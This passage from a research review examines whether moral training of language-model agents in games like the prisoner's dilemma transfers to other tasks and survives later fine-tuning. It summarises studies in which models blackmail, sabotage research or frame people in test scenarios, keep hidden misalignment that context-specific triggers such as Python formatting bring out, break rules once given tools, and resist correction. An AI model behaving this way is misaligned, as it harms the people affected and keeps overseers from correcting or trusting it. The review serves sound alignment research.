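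Without a payoff table, the agent retrained on the deontological reward fell into the same group as the selfish agent, while the agent trained only on the deontological reward did not. The difference might be a trace of the retrained agent's selfish training that the standard games did not reveal. It might also be harmless, because the deontological rule permits defecting against a defector. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often the retrained agent defected after a partner had cooperated. Tennant and colleagues report that training on the game reward produced above-chance defection against cooperators, and suggest that selfishness learned in one setting can appear in others, but they do not discuss the retrained agent separately.

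### A request for the highest score

As in training, the prompt for every game with payoffs asked for the highest possible score in points, which most naturally means the agent's own score. Against a random partner in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent scores more by defecting than by cooperating, so defecting was the correct response. Following the prompt could therefore explain the selfish agent's defection in that game as well as selfishness could.

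The moral agents' cooperation is more impressive because the prompt did not ask for kindness or fairness and, taken literally, asked for something else. Moral training had at least overridden the wording of the request. An agent could do this because it gives weight to its partner's interests, because training changed which answer it associates with a "high score", or because it answers out of habit without using the question.

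Bach or Stravinsky offers a partial check. Against a random partner, cooperating in this game earns the agent 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 1, so an agent maximizing its own score should cooperate. Tennant and colleagues report that each model's choices were generally similar across the five games. The selfish agent therefore seems to have kept defecting even where this earned it fewer points, which suggests that it wasn't following the request very closely either.

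A more direct test would keep the payoffs and change the request, for instance by asking the agent to maximise its partner's score or reach a fair outcome. Tennant and colleagues did not try this. The flat-cleaning story and the three bare prompts omit both the request for points and the payoffs, so they can't show which omission weakened the agents' behaviour.

### How far the claim of generalisation holds

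Tennant and colleagues conclude that moral strategies learned in one game can generalise to other environments. In *MoralReason (2025)*, An and Du object that the training and test scenarios are too similar to prove this. They add that training only on the final answer makes it hard to know how a model reached its decision. This applies especially to agents whose prompt told them not to explain their reasoning and whose answers in training could be no longer than a label.

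The objection is largely right, although similarity is not the main problem. Defective Coordination looks almost identical to the training game, but it was the most revealing of the new games because only there did a habit of cooperating and a concern for the joint payoff lead to different moves. The flat-cleaning story looked quite different from the training game but revealed less, because an agent that simply tended to choose "action3" would have passed it.

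The claim holds in a limited form for the deontological agents. They learned a response to their partner's last move that survived new labels and payoffs, so they had done more than memorise an answer. The utilitarian agents kept making the cooperative move, but without the goal that was supposed to justify it. The claim is weakest for the retrained agents, because the published discussion of the name swap and the reordered tables compares selfish agents with moral ones and does not treat the retrained agents separately.

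A stronger test would use labels with no natural order, such as two unrelated words, and shuffle their positions in every prompt. It would also mix games where cooperating is the considerate move with games where defecting is, so that an agent could not score well by always choosing the same label or position. An agent that still chose the considerate move would have to be using the payoffs.

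## Transfer from the training task to unlike tasks

Every test Tennant and colleagues ran kept some part of the training task, such as the payoff table or the numbered labels. In an unlike task, the agent might run a shop where a family can't pay for medicine, or handle a company's email. If moral training on games improves the agent's conduct in such a task, the improvement can't be explained by the order of the labels or a habit of copying the partner.

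### Games with more than two players

In a public goods game, each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game then multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players. Suppose four players have 10 points each and the pool doubles. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20 points. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the pool of 30 grows to 60 and everyone gets 15 back, so the free-rider, who kept 10, ends with 25. Each point contributed returns only half a point to its contributor, so in a single round a selfish player contributes nothing, and a group of selfish players ends with 10 points each. In the iterated version, the group plays many rounds.

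The temptation is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, but retaliation is harder to target. A player who stops contributing to punish the free-rider also hurts the players who contributed, and there is no single partner whose last move the agent can copy.

According to its abstract, *Pedagogical Games* found that transfer depended heavily on the type of game used in training. It fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games with no moral language. Harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content fell by up to 35 per cent, but only after training on iterated public goods games, not on "pairwise reciprocity games", a description that fits the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The complexity of the environment also had to match the model's capability.

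The 35 per cent figure is the largest reduction, not an average, and the abstract does not explain why training on the pairwise games failed. One possibility is that an agent can solve those games with a shortcut, such as repeating its partner's last label, which would not help in a task without labels. A public goods game has no such simple rule, so a moral reward may teach the agent more about how its choices affect other players. This is conjecture, but whatever the explanation, the result is a reason to doubt that the retrained Gemma agents will behave better outside games, because they trained only on a pairwise game.

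The condition about capability makes failures to transfer harder to interpret, because the cause may be the moral reward or games that were too simple or too complex for the model.

Adding harder games does not reliably help either. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that a curriculum of progressively more complex games lowered agents' payoffs by 27.4 per cent in an iterated public goods game with punishment. They conclude that the results of such curricula depend heavily on their design. Lower payoffs do not necessarily mean worse conduct, however.

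### From the prisoner's dilemma to moral stories

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) tested transfer from the prisoner's dilemma directly. Singh trained three language models against a tit-for-tat partner for up to 200 episodes, using PPO and low-rank adapters as in the Gemma experiment. One version of each model received only the game's points. A second also received a moral reward for its actions, and a third instead received a reward for its moral reasoning, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 0 to 4. Both moral rewards had a weight of 0.5.

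Singh's team then tested the models on 30 short stories about topics such as corruption, loyalty and whistleblowing, each with four possible actions. The team had rated every action from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, so a lower score means better conduct. The models also answered 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong from ETHICS, an existing question set. The table gives the average story score, followed by the percentage of ETHICS questions answered correctly.

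| Training | Gemma, 27 billion parameters | Gemma, 9 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048; 78.0% | 0.050; 81.0% | 0.086; 62.5% |
| Game points only | 0.046; 77.5% | 0.083; 81.0% | 0.069; 63.5% |
| Points and moral reward for actions | 0.035; 66.5% | 0.072; 83.0% | 0.065; 63.0% |
| Points and reward for moral reasoning | 0.032; 66.5% | 0.067; 83.5% | 0.072; 62.5% |

The largest model behaved slightly better in the stories after moral training. The 9-billion-parameter model behaved slightly worse than it had with no game training, though better than after selfish training. Llama's scores improved after every kind of training, including selfish training, so its improvement can't be credited to the moral reward. With only 30 stories, differences of 0.01 to 0.03 may be due to chance. Singh writes that rewarding reasoning gives the most ethical behaviour at larger scales,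 but this holds only for the largest of the three models.

The fall in the largest model's ETHICS score is harder to dismiss. The score dropped by 11.5 percentage points after either kind of moral training, but by half a point after selfish training on the same game. Singh checked that the model still gave readable answers, so the training had changed its judgements. The accuracy figure does not show whether the model had become too strict or too lenient.

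These results fit the finding that pairwise games transfer poorly, but they are weak evidence for it. The untrained models already scored close to zero in the stories, so moral training had little to improve. None of the models had first learned to exploit its partner, so the experiment tests moral training rather than retraining.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the choice

An and Du had objected that the Gemma tests were too similar to the training. Their own experiment, in *MoralReason*, used 680 dilemmas instead of games. Each dilemma had two possible actions, and human annotators had disagreed about it. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned about each one from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-ethics viewpoint (virtue ethics concerns what sort of person one should be) and chose the action each viewpoint favoured.

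An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three viewpoints did not all agree. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 119 of these, with a separate run for each viewpoint. They set aside another 50 for testing. The model earned 3 points for choosing the action that the target viewpoint favoured, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was associated with the viewpoint, up to a maximum of 2 points.

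Word points are limited so that a model can't make up for choosing the wrong action by saying the right things. The wrong action earns 1 point even with every bonus, while the right one earns 3 with none. But the model gets the bonus for the words it uses, whether or not its argument supports its choice, so the method rewards reasoning only loosely.

On the held-out dilemmas, the utilitarian alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue-ethics score started at 0.586, and training only lowered it. An and Du suggest that the reward could add little because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics.

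An and Du calculate these scores by taking the share of choices that fit each viewpoint and applying a softmax, a formula that turns the three shares into numbers that add up to 1. The softmax can greatly enlarge the differences between the shares. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, for example, shares of 70, 50 and 50 per cent would become scores of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

The published scores are the best each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The utilitarian model did best at the final step, so this choice doesn't affect its score. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then declined, so its score at the end of training was lower than the published one.

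The order of the options may also have helped. In the evaluation data, the first option was the deontological choice in 74.7 per cent of cases and the utilitarian choice in 58.5 per cent. If the prompts kept this order, a model could match the deontological answer about three times in four by always picking the first option, much as the Gemma agents could succeed by picking "action3".

The results show that a model can learn a viewpoint from 119 dilemmas and apply it to new ones, at least in the utilitarian case. But the test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas and had the same two-option format, and the same model supplied the answers to both. An and Du's objection to the game experiments therefore also applies to their own test.

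### Worked examples from one dilemma

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* tested transfer over a greater distance. Its authors, Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen, made two versions of GPT-4o, each from 400 worked examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The examples for the "rational" version showed how to maximise the player's own expected points. Those for the "moral" version maximised

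U = (1 − κ) × own expected points + κ × own points if the partner used the same strategy

with κ set at 0.5. The added term expresses Kant's idea that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Each example included the calculation that led to the answer.

The researchers then tested both versions in two other games. In the Trust Game, one player can invest money with another, who may return part of the proceeds or keep everything. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other refuses it. The figures below are averages over six sets of payoffs for each game. The human figures come from an earlier experiment.

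| Behaviour | Humans | GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after the partner cooperates (training game) | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the Trust Game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal split in the Ultimatum Game | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The rational version had learned to play the training game perfectly as second mover. In the Trust Game, however, it returned the money more than half the time, although keeping it always earned more. It also refused every 85–15 split, though refusing earned it 10 points and accepting would have earned 15. A purely self-interested player would do neither. The moral version accepted the same split only 2 per cent of the time, although its formula also gives no reason to refuse. Training on one game had changed behaviour in the others, but not in the way the formulas required.

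Unlike the utilitarian Gemma agent, the moral version used the payoffs in the training game. In one of the six sets of payoffs, two players would average more by taking turns betraying each other than by always cooperating. With that set, the moral version returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for each of the other five. The calculations in its training examples may have helped, but those examples also covered hundreds of different payoffs, while Gemma trained on a single table.

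Some differences between the two versions also appeared in tasks that did not resemble a payoff matrix. When asked about self-driving cars, both approved of cars that save the most lives, but the rational version became less willing to buy one when the scenario put its family at risk. The moral version's answers did not depend on who the passengers were. When the models set prices for competing firms, all of them charged more than the competitive price if the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion. The untrained GPT-4o charged the most and the moral version the least.

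This is better evidence of transfer to unlike tasks than a test with a new pair of labels, but the model already cooperated far more than people do before the "moral" training, which made it slightly less cooperative in the training game. Still, the experiment shows that a few hundred examples from one game can affect a model's behavior in other tasks.

### Corrections that depend on context

Researchers have done more work on correcting bad behaviour in language models that don't play games. This work covers other kinds of misconduct, but it shows that a correction can succeed in standard tests and fail elsewhere.

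Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user. Earlier work had found that such models also behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues tried to correct this by further training the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. They asked the same questions again with a harmless instruction to format the answer as a text string in Python, which resembles the original training on code.

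They also mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. The bad examples were the insecure code in one version and recipes in another, which included poison whenever the dish contained fish. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a reminder of the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
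| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sample questions |

The mixtures are the clearest example of a superficial change. One model gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when asked to write in Python format, but a developer who asked only ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong with it. With the fish recipes, mentioning a fishing trip instead of a road trip could be enough to prompt misaligned answers.

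Training on insecure code and then on good chats is closer to moral retraining, and its result is much less alarming. With the Python instruction, about one answer in 240 was misaligned, and these answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues report that this is ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The correction was therefore incomplete, but it extended well beyond ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues add that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in 2025, in a model that had later been trained with human feedback.

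Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is relevant to game-playing agents because PPO and GRPO train a model on its own answers, whereas most of the models above learned from answers written by another source. They taught GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction in every prompt that made this acceptable. When they later repeated that instruction with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time if it had trained on another model's answers and 11.6 per cent if it had trained on its own. Training on its own answers also eliminated misaligned answers when the instruction was only similar to the original. In a related test, however, this method did not substantially help Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning may therefore make behaviour less dependent on the training context, but not reliably.

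Moving from talking to acting can affect an agent's behaviour as much as a change of subject. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two models as chatbots and as agents with tools for carrying out financial transactions, using the same prompts and rules across 1,500 scenarios. Both models followed the rules every time as chatbots but broke them in up to 85 per cent of cases when they had the tools. An agent that says it would cooperate, or that condemns exploitation in a story, may therefore behave differently when its choices take effect.

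### Training near the test and far from it

Anthropic's researchers found the same gap between chat and action. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces bad conduct in the Claude 4 models to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, without any tool use. That training had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for models that acted on their own.

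In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 worked in a fictional setting where it could further its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of training examples, reporting each set's size in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
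| The same, with answers that discuss ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The result in the 15 per cent row is surprising because all of those examples showed the model resisting a temptation very similar to those in the tests. Demonstrating the right action had little effect, even in situations close to the tests, but adding reasons made the examples far more effective.

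The advice examples were the least similar to the tests, because they contained only conversation and the user, not the model, was in difficulty. Yet they worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. Their subject does not explain this result. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written description of the values it wants the model to have, misconduct was 19 per cent, barely better than with no training.

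Training on the advice examples also gave the best results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the tests and hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. Kutasov and colleagues still draw a sensible warning from it, that training on a test can hide a problem without fixing it.

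Training on documents about Claude's intended values, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail and none of the material demonstrated how to behave in a chat.

More varied training situations had a smaller effect. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to chat exercises in which users made harmful requests. The model's behavior in the blackmail and sabotage tests then improved somewhat faster during training. Simply mentioning tools seems to have helped the model apply what it learned in chat to situations where it used tools.

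Singh's experiment, by contrast, suggests that training on reasons has little advantage over training on actions, since rewarding moral reasoning had about the same effect as rewarding moral actions. But Singh's models received only a score for their reasoning, whereas Claude learned from complete written answers. A score can mark reasoning as poor without giving the model an example of better reasoning.

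### What carries over to game players

The simplest game players cannot transfer what they learn to unlike tasks. A Q-learner with eight numbers in its table, for example, has no entries for situations outside the game. A language model can connect a game with other situations because it learned about both from text. Claude had far more of this knowledge than Gemma2-2b-it and had already received extensive safety training, so a small game player may gain much less from the same kind of training.

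The context problem would also differ. Dubiński and colleagues' models learned bad conduct from code and good conduct from chat, so the two kinds of training came with different cues. In the Gemma experiment, the selfish and moral phases used the same prompts, so a cue from the selfish phase would also be a cue from the moral phase and would be unlikely to bring back defection by itself. The greater risk is in situations that don't closely resemble either phase, if selfishness spread to them but the moral retraining did not.

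In Singh's results, training on the game's points alone left the largest model's story score and ETHICS accuracy almost unchanged, but worsened the 9-billion-parameter model's story score from 0.050 to 0.083. Moral retraining needs to transfer to other tasks only if exploitation has spread to them from the game. If it has, a retrained agent could behave well in the game and still behave badly elsewhere.

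To test whether moral retraining transfers, researchers would need to compare three copies of the same model on tasks unlike the training game: one with no game training, one trained to exploit, and one trained to exploit and then retrained with a moral reward. Retraining some copies on the prisoner's dilemma and others on a public goods game would show whether the advantage that *Pedagogical Games* reports also holds for agents that start out as exploiters. The test tasks should let the agents act as well as talk, and should be ones where the model without game training misbehaves often enough to leave room for improvement.

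## Further training towards other goals

A developer who has retrained an exploitative agent will probably go on training it, perhaps to make it more helpful, better at finishing tasks or more knowledgeable about chemistry. This training may not reward exploitation, so the game-theoretic reasons for reversion may not apply. But it changes the same network, so the agent's moral behaviour can weaken as a side effect.

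Three of the four relevant studies used language models that answer questions or operate software tools, and the fourth used small networks that choose between finishing a task and keeping a rule. None started with a retrained prisoner's-dilemma player, so applying their results to game-playing agents is an inference.

### A measure of persistence

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, compares three copies of a model. One copy trains only for safety, another only for helpfulness, and the third for safety and then helpfulness. The persistence of the safety training is

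(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness alone) / (safety after safety alone − safety after helpfulness alone)

A value of 1 means the helpfulness stage did not reduce safety, and 0 means the third copy ended up no safer than the copy trained only for helpfulness.

The same measure would work for an agent that plays games. In a hypothetical example, an agent trained only on a moral reward cooperates in 90 per cent of rounds, and an agent trained only to write good emails cooperates in 30 per cent. An agent given moral training and then email training cooperates in 75 per cent. Its persistence is (75 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.75, so three-quarters of the difference between the first two agents remains.

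The measure becomes unreliable when the second kind of training does little harm by itself. If email training alone left an agent cooperating in 85 per cent of rounds, the denominator would be only 5 points, and a chance difference of 2 points in the final result would change the score by 0.4. Plaut reports that the denominator was never small enough to cause this problem. A high score can also mean that the second stage taught the agent very little, which matters for Plaut's results.

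### Safety and helpfulness in agents with tools

Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model works with simulated software tools. Most requests are legitimate, and the danger is that the model will handle them carelessly. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much larger. Even though its developer had already trained it for safety, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order in the patient's records. After Plaut's safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

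Plaut trained four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first for safety and then for helpfulness. Plaut added the safety stage because the models were already careless. The original expectation was that they would start out safe and that helpfulness training would make them careless. Both stages used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of attempts at the same task and makes the better attempt more probable relative to the worse one. DPO also penalises drift from a reference model, and a setting called β controls how strongly. In the second stage, the reference was the model that the first stage had produced.

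Each model was trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half. Two other language models gave separate scores for safety and helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 3, and each scored only the models that had not been trained on its scores. Plaut also reversed the order of the stages to see whether models would remain helpful after safety training.

| Model | Safety persistence, β = 0.05 | Safety persistence, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness persistence, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness persistence, β = 0.1 |
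|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, 84 per cent of the safety gain survived helpfulness training, while safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain. The drift penalty can't explain this result by itself, because it was equally strong in the first stage, when the models changed much more. It also can't explain why the safety gain survived and the helpfulness gain mostly did not. The value above 1 is probably noise.

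The 84 per cent figure is less encouraging than it looks. The models that went through both stages stayed safer than those trained only for helpfulness, but they also stayed less helpful. For the most part, they had not learned the new goal. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, and if it was, the high persistence shows little about how durable the safety training is.

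Across all the training sequences, models that gained safety tended to lose helpfulness, and a straight line accounts for 77 per cent of the variation. Even training on both goals at once gave a result on the same line. Yet the training data contained attempts that scored well on both, for example by looking up the missing information before acting. There were far fewer training pairs for the combined goal, which may be why the models didn't learn to do this.

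Plaut contrasts these findings with earlier studies of chat models, in which further training on harmless material could make the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Asking for a missing dose is a different skill from refusing, and it is part of doing the job well, so helpfulness training is less likely to remove it. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is similar because it also improves the agent's own score, whereas cooperating with a partner who never retaliates does not.

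### Harmful fine-tuning as a test

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used a second stage that trained directly against good conduct. They first wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risk and openness to correction. They then used a language model to generate realistic conversations in which these traits were hard to show, in fields such as health, law and education. Each conversation had criteria for a good answer, and the reward depended on meeting them. These conversations made up 5 per cent of the reinforcement-learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's usual mixture.

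The model trained this way did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than a model given the same amount of training on the usual mixture alone. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of these tests. The improvement therefore came from rewarding the traits, not just from the subject matter of the conversations.

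To test whether the change would last, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to an earlier version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
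| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training reduced the average fall by 0.26 points on the three broad tests but by only 0.07 on the two health tests. So it did little to stop the model from learning the bad behaviour it was fine-tuned on, but much more to stop that behaviour from spreading. If the same pattern held for a retrained game player, further training on game points could still teach it to exploit partners in that game, but its behaviour elsewhere might worsen less.

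Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the comparison. Only one of the two models had been through reinforcement learning, and 95 per cent of that training had nothing to do with the traits. A long course of ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the model just as resistant. A fair comparison would have used the model trained on the usual mixture alone, as most of their other tests did.

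### What replay does

In ordinary sequential training, the second stage does not use examples from the first. Each update improves the network's performance on the new examples regardless of its effect on the old ones, so the network can lose what it had learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, where the trainer stores earlier examples and mixes them into later training so that the updates have to fit both.

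In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) isolated the effect of replay in small neural networks. Each network saw one of 144 situations and gave a probability of finishing a task. The situations were described by how much was at stake in finishing the task and how much in observing a rule. In the first environment, which stood for human judgement, finishing the task only sometimes earned the reward. In 60 of the situations it never did, so finishing the task there counted as a violation. The second environment, a "sandbox", always rewarded finishing the task.

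Training ran for 20,000 rounds in the human environment (about 139 exposures to each situation) and then 3,000 in the sandbox (about 21). Some networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward, while others used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. Networks without replay learned only from the newest observation, while those with full replay drew examples from their whole history. Both groups received the same number of updates.

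| Network | Exposures to each situation in the sandbox | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the reward, no replay | 3.5 | Above 0.97 |
| Predicts the reward, full replay | 21 | 0.12 |
| REINFORCE, no replay | 10 | 1.0 |
| REINFORCE, full replay | 21 | About 0 |

Without replay, training in the sandbox almost completely undid the previous 20,000 rounds of training, even for the REINFORCE network, which had learned to follow the rule almost every time and so rarely tried the alternative. The reversal was slightly slower than the figure of 3.5 exposures suggests, because that figure is per situation. The networks were learning from all 144 situations at once, so it amounts to about 500 rounds.

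Simple counting explains most of the protection that replay gave. Imagine a learner that finishes the task as often as its records say this earned the reward, starting with one imaginary observation on each side. After N exposures that rewarded the rule and n that rewarded the task, its probability of a violation is

(1 + n) / (2 + N + n)

With N = 139 and n = 21, the formula gives 22/162, or about 0.14, close to the 0.12 for the predicting network with full replay. The formula also shows that replay delays reversal but does not prevent it. The probability of a violation reaches one half when n equals N, so another 118 exposures in the sandbox would have made violations as common as good conduct.

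Suppose a learner gradually forgets its earlier training, with each new observation moving its probability of keeping to the rule a tenth of the way towards the latest result. After n exposures in the sandbox, that probability is at most 0.9ⁿ, however long the earlier training lasted, so it falls below one half by the seventh exposure.

Isolated violations also appear well before the usual behaviour changes. According to Brennan and colleagues, a counting learner with 100 good exposures needs 100 exposures in the sandbox to reverse, but an observer who checks one decision at each exposure will probably see a violation within 12. With 1,000 good exposures, the figures are 1,000 and 37. Longer moral training therefore delays the first lapse much less than a full return to the old behaviour, so experimenters have to say whether "persistence" ends at the first lapse or at the full return.

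These are small networks with two inputs, and Brennan and colleagues don't claim that language models would behave the same way. But in the 60 situations with a firm rule, the sandbox rewards the action that earlier training discouraged. Of the setups in these studies, this is the closest to rewarding a retrained agent with game points again while it plays a partner who never retaliates. PPO normally learns from moves the agent has just made, so a retrained Gemma would have had no replay unless its trainers had added it.

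### When the bad training comes first

A retrained exploiter is trained in the opposite order, with the selfish phase before the moral one. Brennan and colleagues tested this order too, with 2,000 rounds in the sandbox followed by 20,000 in the human environment. Without replay, the predicting network's violation probability fell below 0.1 within about 30 rounds, but with full replay it was still about 0.1 after all 20,000.

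The counting formula gives nearly the same figure, 15/155 or about 0.10, because the sandbox provided about 14 exposures and the human environment 139. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take nearly 1,500 good exposures to each situation, more than ten times as many as the learner had. Because replay preserves bad experience just as it preserves good, someone retraining an exploiter should start storing examples only when the moral phase begins.

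The counting learner's final result depends only on the totals, not on their order, while a learner with a short memory always ends up adapted to its latest environment. Plaut's models fit neither pattern, because the safety stage had the greater influence in both orders. It is therefore hard to predict from order alone how a retrained agent will behave after a third phase of training.

### New subject matter

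Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing matters in language model training even when the content is the same. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they added short first-person reflections to about a tenth of the training documents, each commenting on the text in light of a written set of values. They included the reflections from the start of training for some of these models and only near the end for others. They then trained all the models on the same example conversations.

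Early reflections gave the models a better grasp of the written values and led to better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Late reflections had little effect on either, but they were enough to make the models resist attempts to trick them into answering harmful requests.

Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry. This material did not reward bad conduct, yet every model did worse on the value tests afterwards. The models whose training had included the reflections from the start still scored higher than the others, so the early training had a lasting effect, although it did not preserve their original conduct. It did not protect the models' resistance to harmful requests in the same way. On one set of direct requests, the success rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model.

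When the researchers added 3,000 of the earlier safety examples to the chemistry samples, the success rate stayed at about 2 per cent and the value scores recovered in all the models. Part of the fall in those scores may have come from trouble with the answer format rather than lost values. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and Minder and colleagues had to begin the answer for them. A retrained game player could similarly forget the permitted labels, and an experimenter might mistake this for a loss of cooperation.

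### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the two goals conflicted more strongly in some studies than in others. Brennan and colleagues' sandbox rewarded violations every time. The medical fine-tuning rewarded bad advice directly, and it damaged the trait-trained model's medical advice more than its other behavior. In Plaut's helpfulness training, an attempt could be both safe and helpful.

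But conflict can't be the whole explanation, because harmless chemistry lessons considerably weakened every model's resistance to harmful requests, while helpfulness training reduced safety only modestly in Plaut's agents. The type of training probably also matters. DPO trains a model on comparisons between attempts at the same kind of task, so the model practises acting as an agent throughout. The chemistry samples gave the models new text to imitate but no practice at refusing.

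Replay had the largest effect in the two studies that varied it, but the amount needed depends on the conflict. In the chemistry experiment, one safety example for every 20 new ones was enough. In the sandbox experiment, about 87 per cent of the stored history came from the human environment even at the end of the second stage.

The standard payoffs show why 5 per cent would probably be too little for a game player. Suppose that the agent trains on game points with a partner who always cooperates, and that a share r of the rounds still carries the deontological reward instead. Defecting gains 1 point in the game rounds and loses 3 in the replayed ones, so on average it gains

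(1 − r) − 3r = 1 − 4r

Cooperation is the better move only if r is above one quarter. With the utilitarian reward, which favours cooperation by 2 points, r would have to be above one third. Both thresholds assume that the agent can't tell the two kinds of round apart. If it can, it may learn to cooperate in the replayed rounds and defect in the others.

With replay, the experiment also no longer tests whether cooperation outlasts the moral reward, because the reward has only become less frequent. An agent may keep cooperating because a quarter of its training still punishes defection. The chemistry result is encouraging for developers who can keep the old examples, but it provides little evidence about whether conduct would last without them.

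The penalty for drift may protect earlier training, but only if it measures drift from the model which that training produced. Plaut's second stage penalized drift from the safety-trained model. Gemma's penalty measured drift from the original model, before any training on games, so it would not have favoured the retrained agent's cooperation in particular. Brennan and colleagues expect a stronger penalty to make language models more resistant to a sandbox, but have not tested this. In Plaut's experiment, halving the penalty's strength, β, left average safety persistence at 0.84, so the strength made little difference within that range.

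The length of the second stage is the hardest factor to compare. Plaut's full set held roughly 10,000 to 13,000 pairs of attempts, and the helpfulness stage made one pass through only those from the training half of the tasks. Minder and colleagues used 60,000 samples, and the sandbox lasted 3,000 rounds. A persistence of 0.84 after one pass could mean that conduct was stable or that it was still eroding. Only Brennan and colleagues followed behaviour throughout the second stage, and their full-replay networks were early in a slow decline if the counting formula is right.

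### Resistance to legitimate correction

Designers make mistakes, and behaviour that resists bad training may also resist a justified correction. Resistance here means only that training changes the behaviour slowly. The agent doesn't have to notice the training or try to avoid it.

The counting formula depends only on the number of observations on each side, not on whether the new ones are legitimate. Brennan and colleagues consider a learner that starts as if it had already seen 10,000 cases in which the rule was right. After 100 real exposures that support the rule, reversing its behaviour would take about 10,100 sandbox exposures, compared with 100 for a learner that started without that bias.

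Suppose the designer was wrong, and people want the forbidden action in 5 per cent of cases. After 1,000 exposures, the biased learner would take that action less than 0.5 per cent of the time, while the unbiased one would take it close to 5 per cent of the time. A learner under an absolute prohibition would never take it, however many exposures it had.

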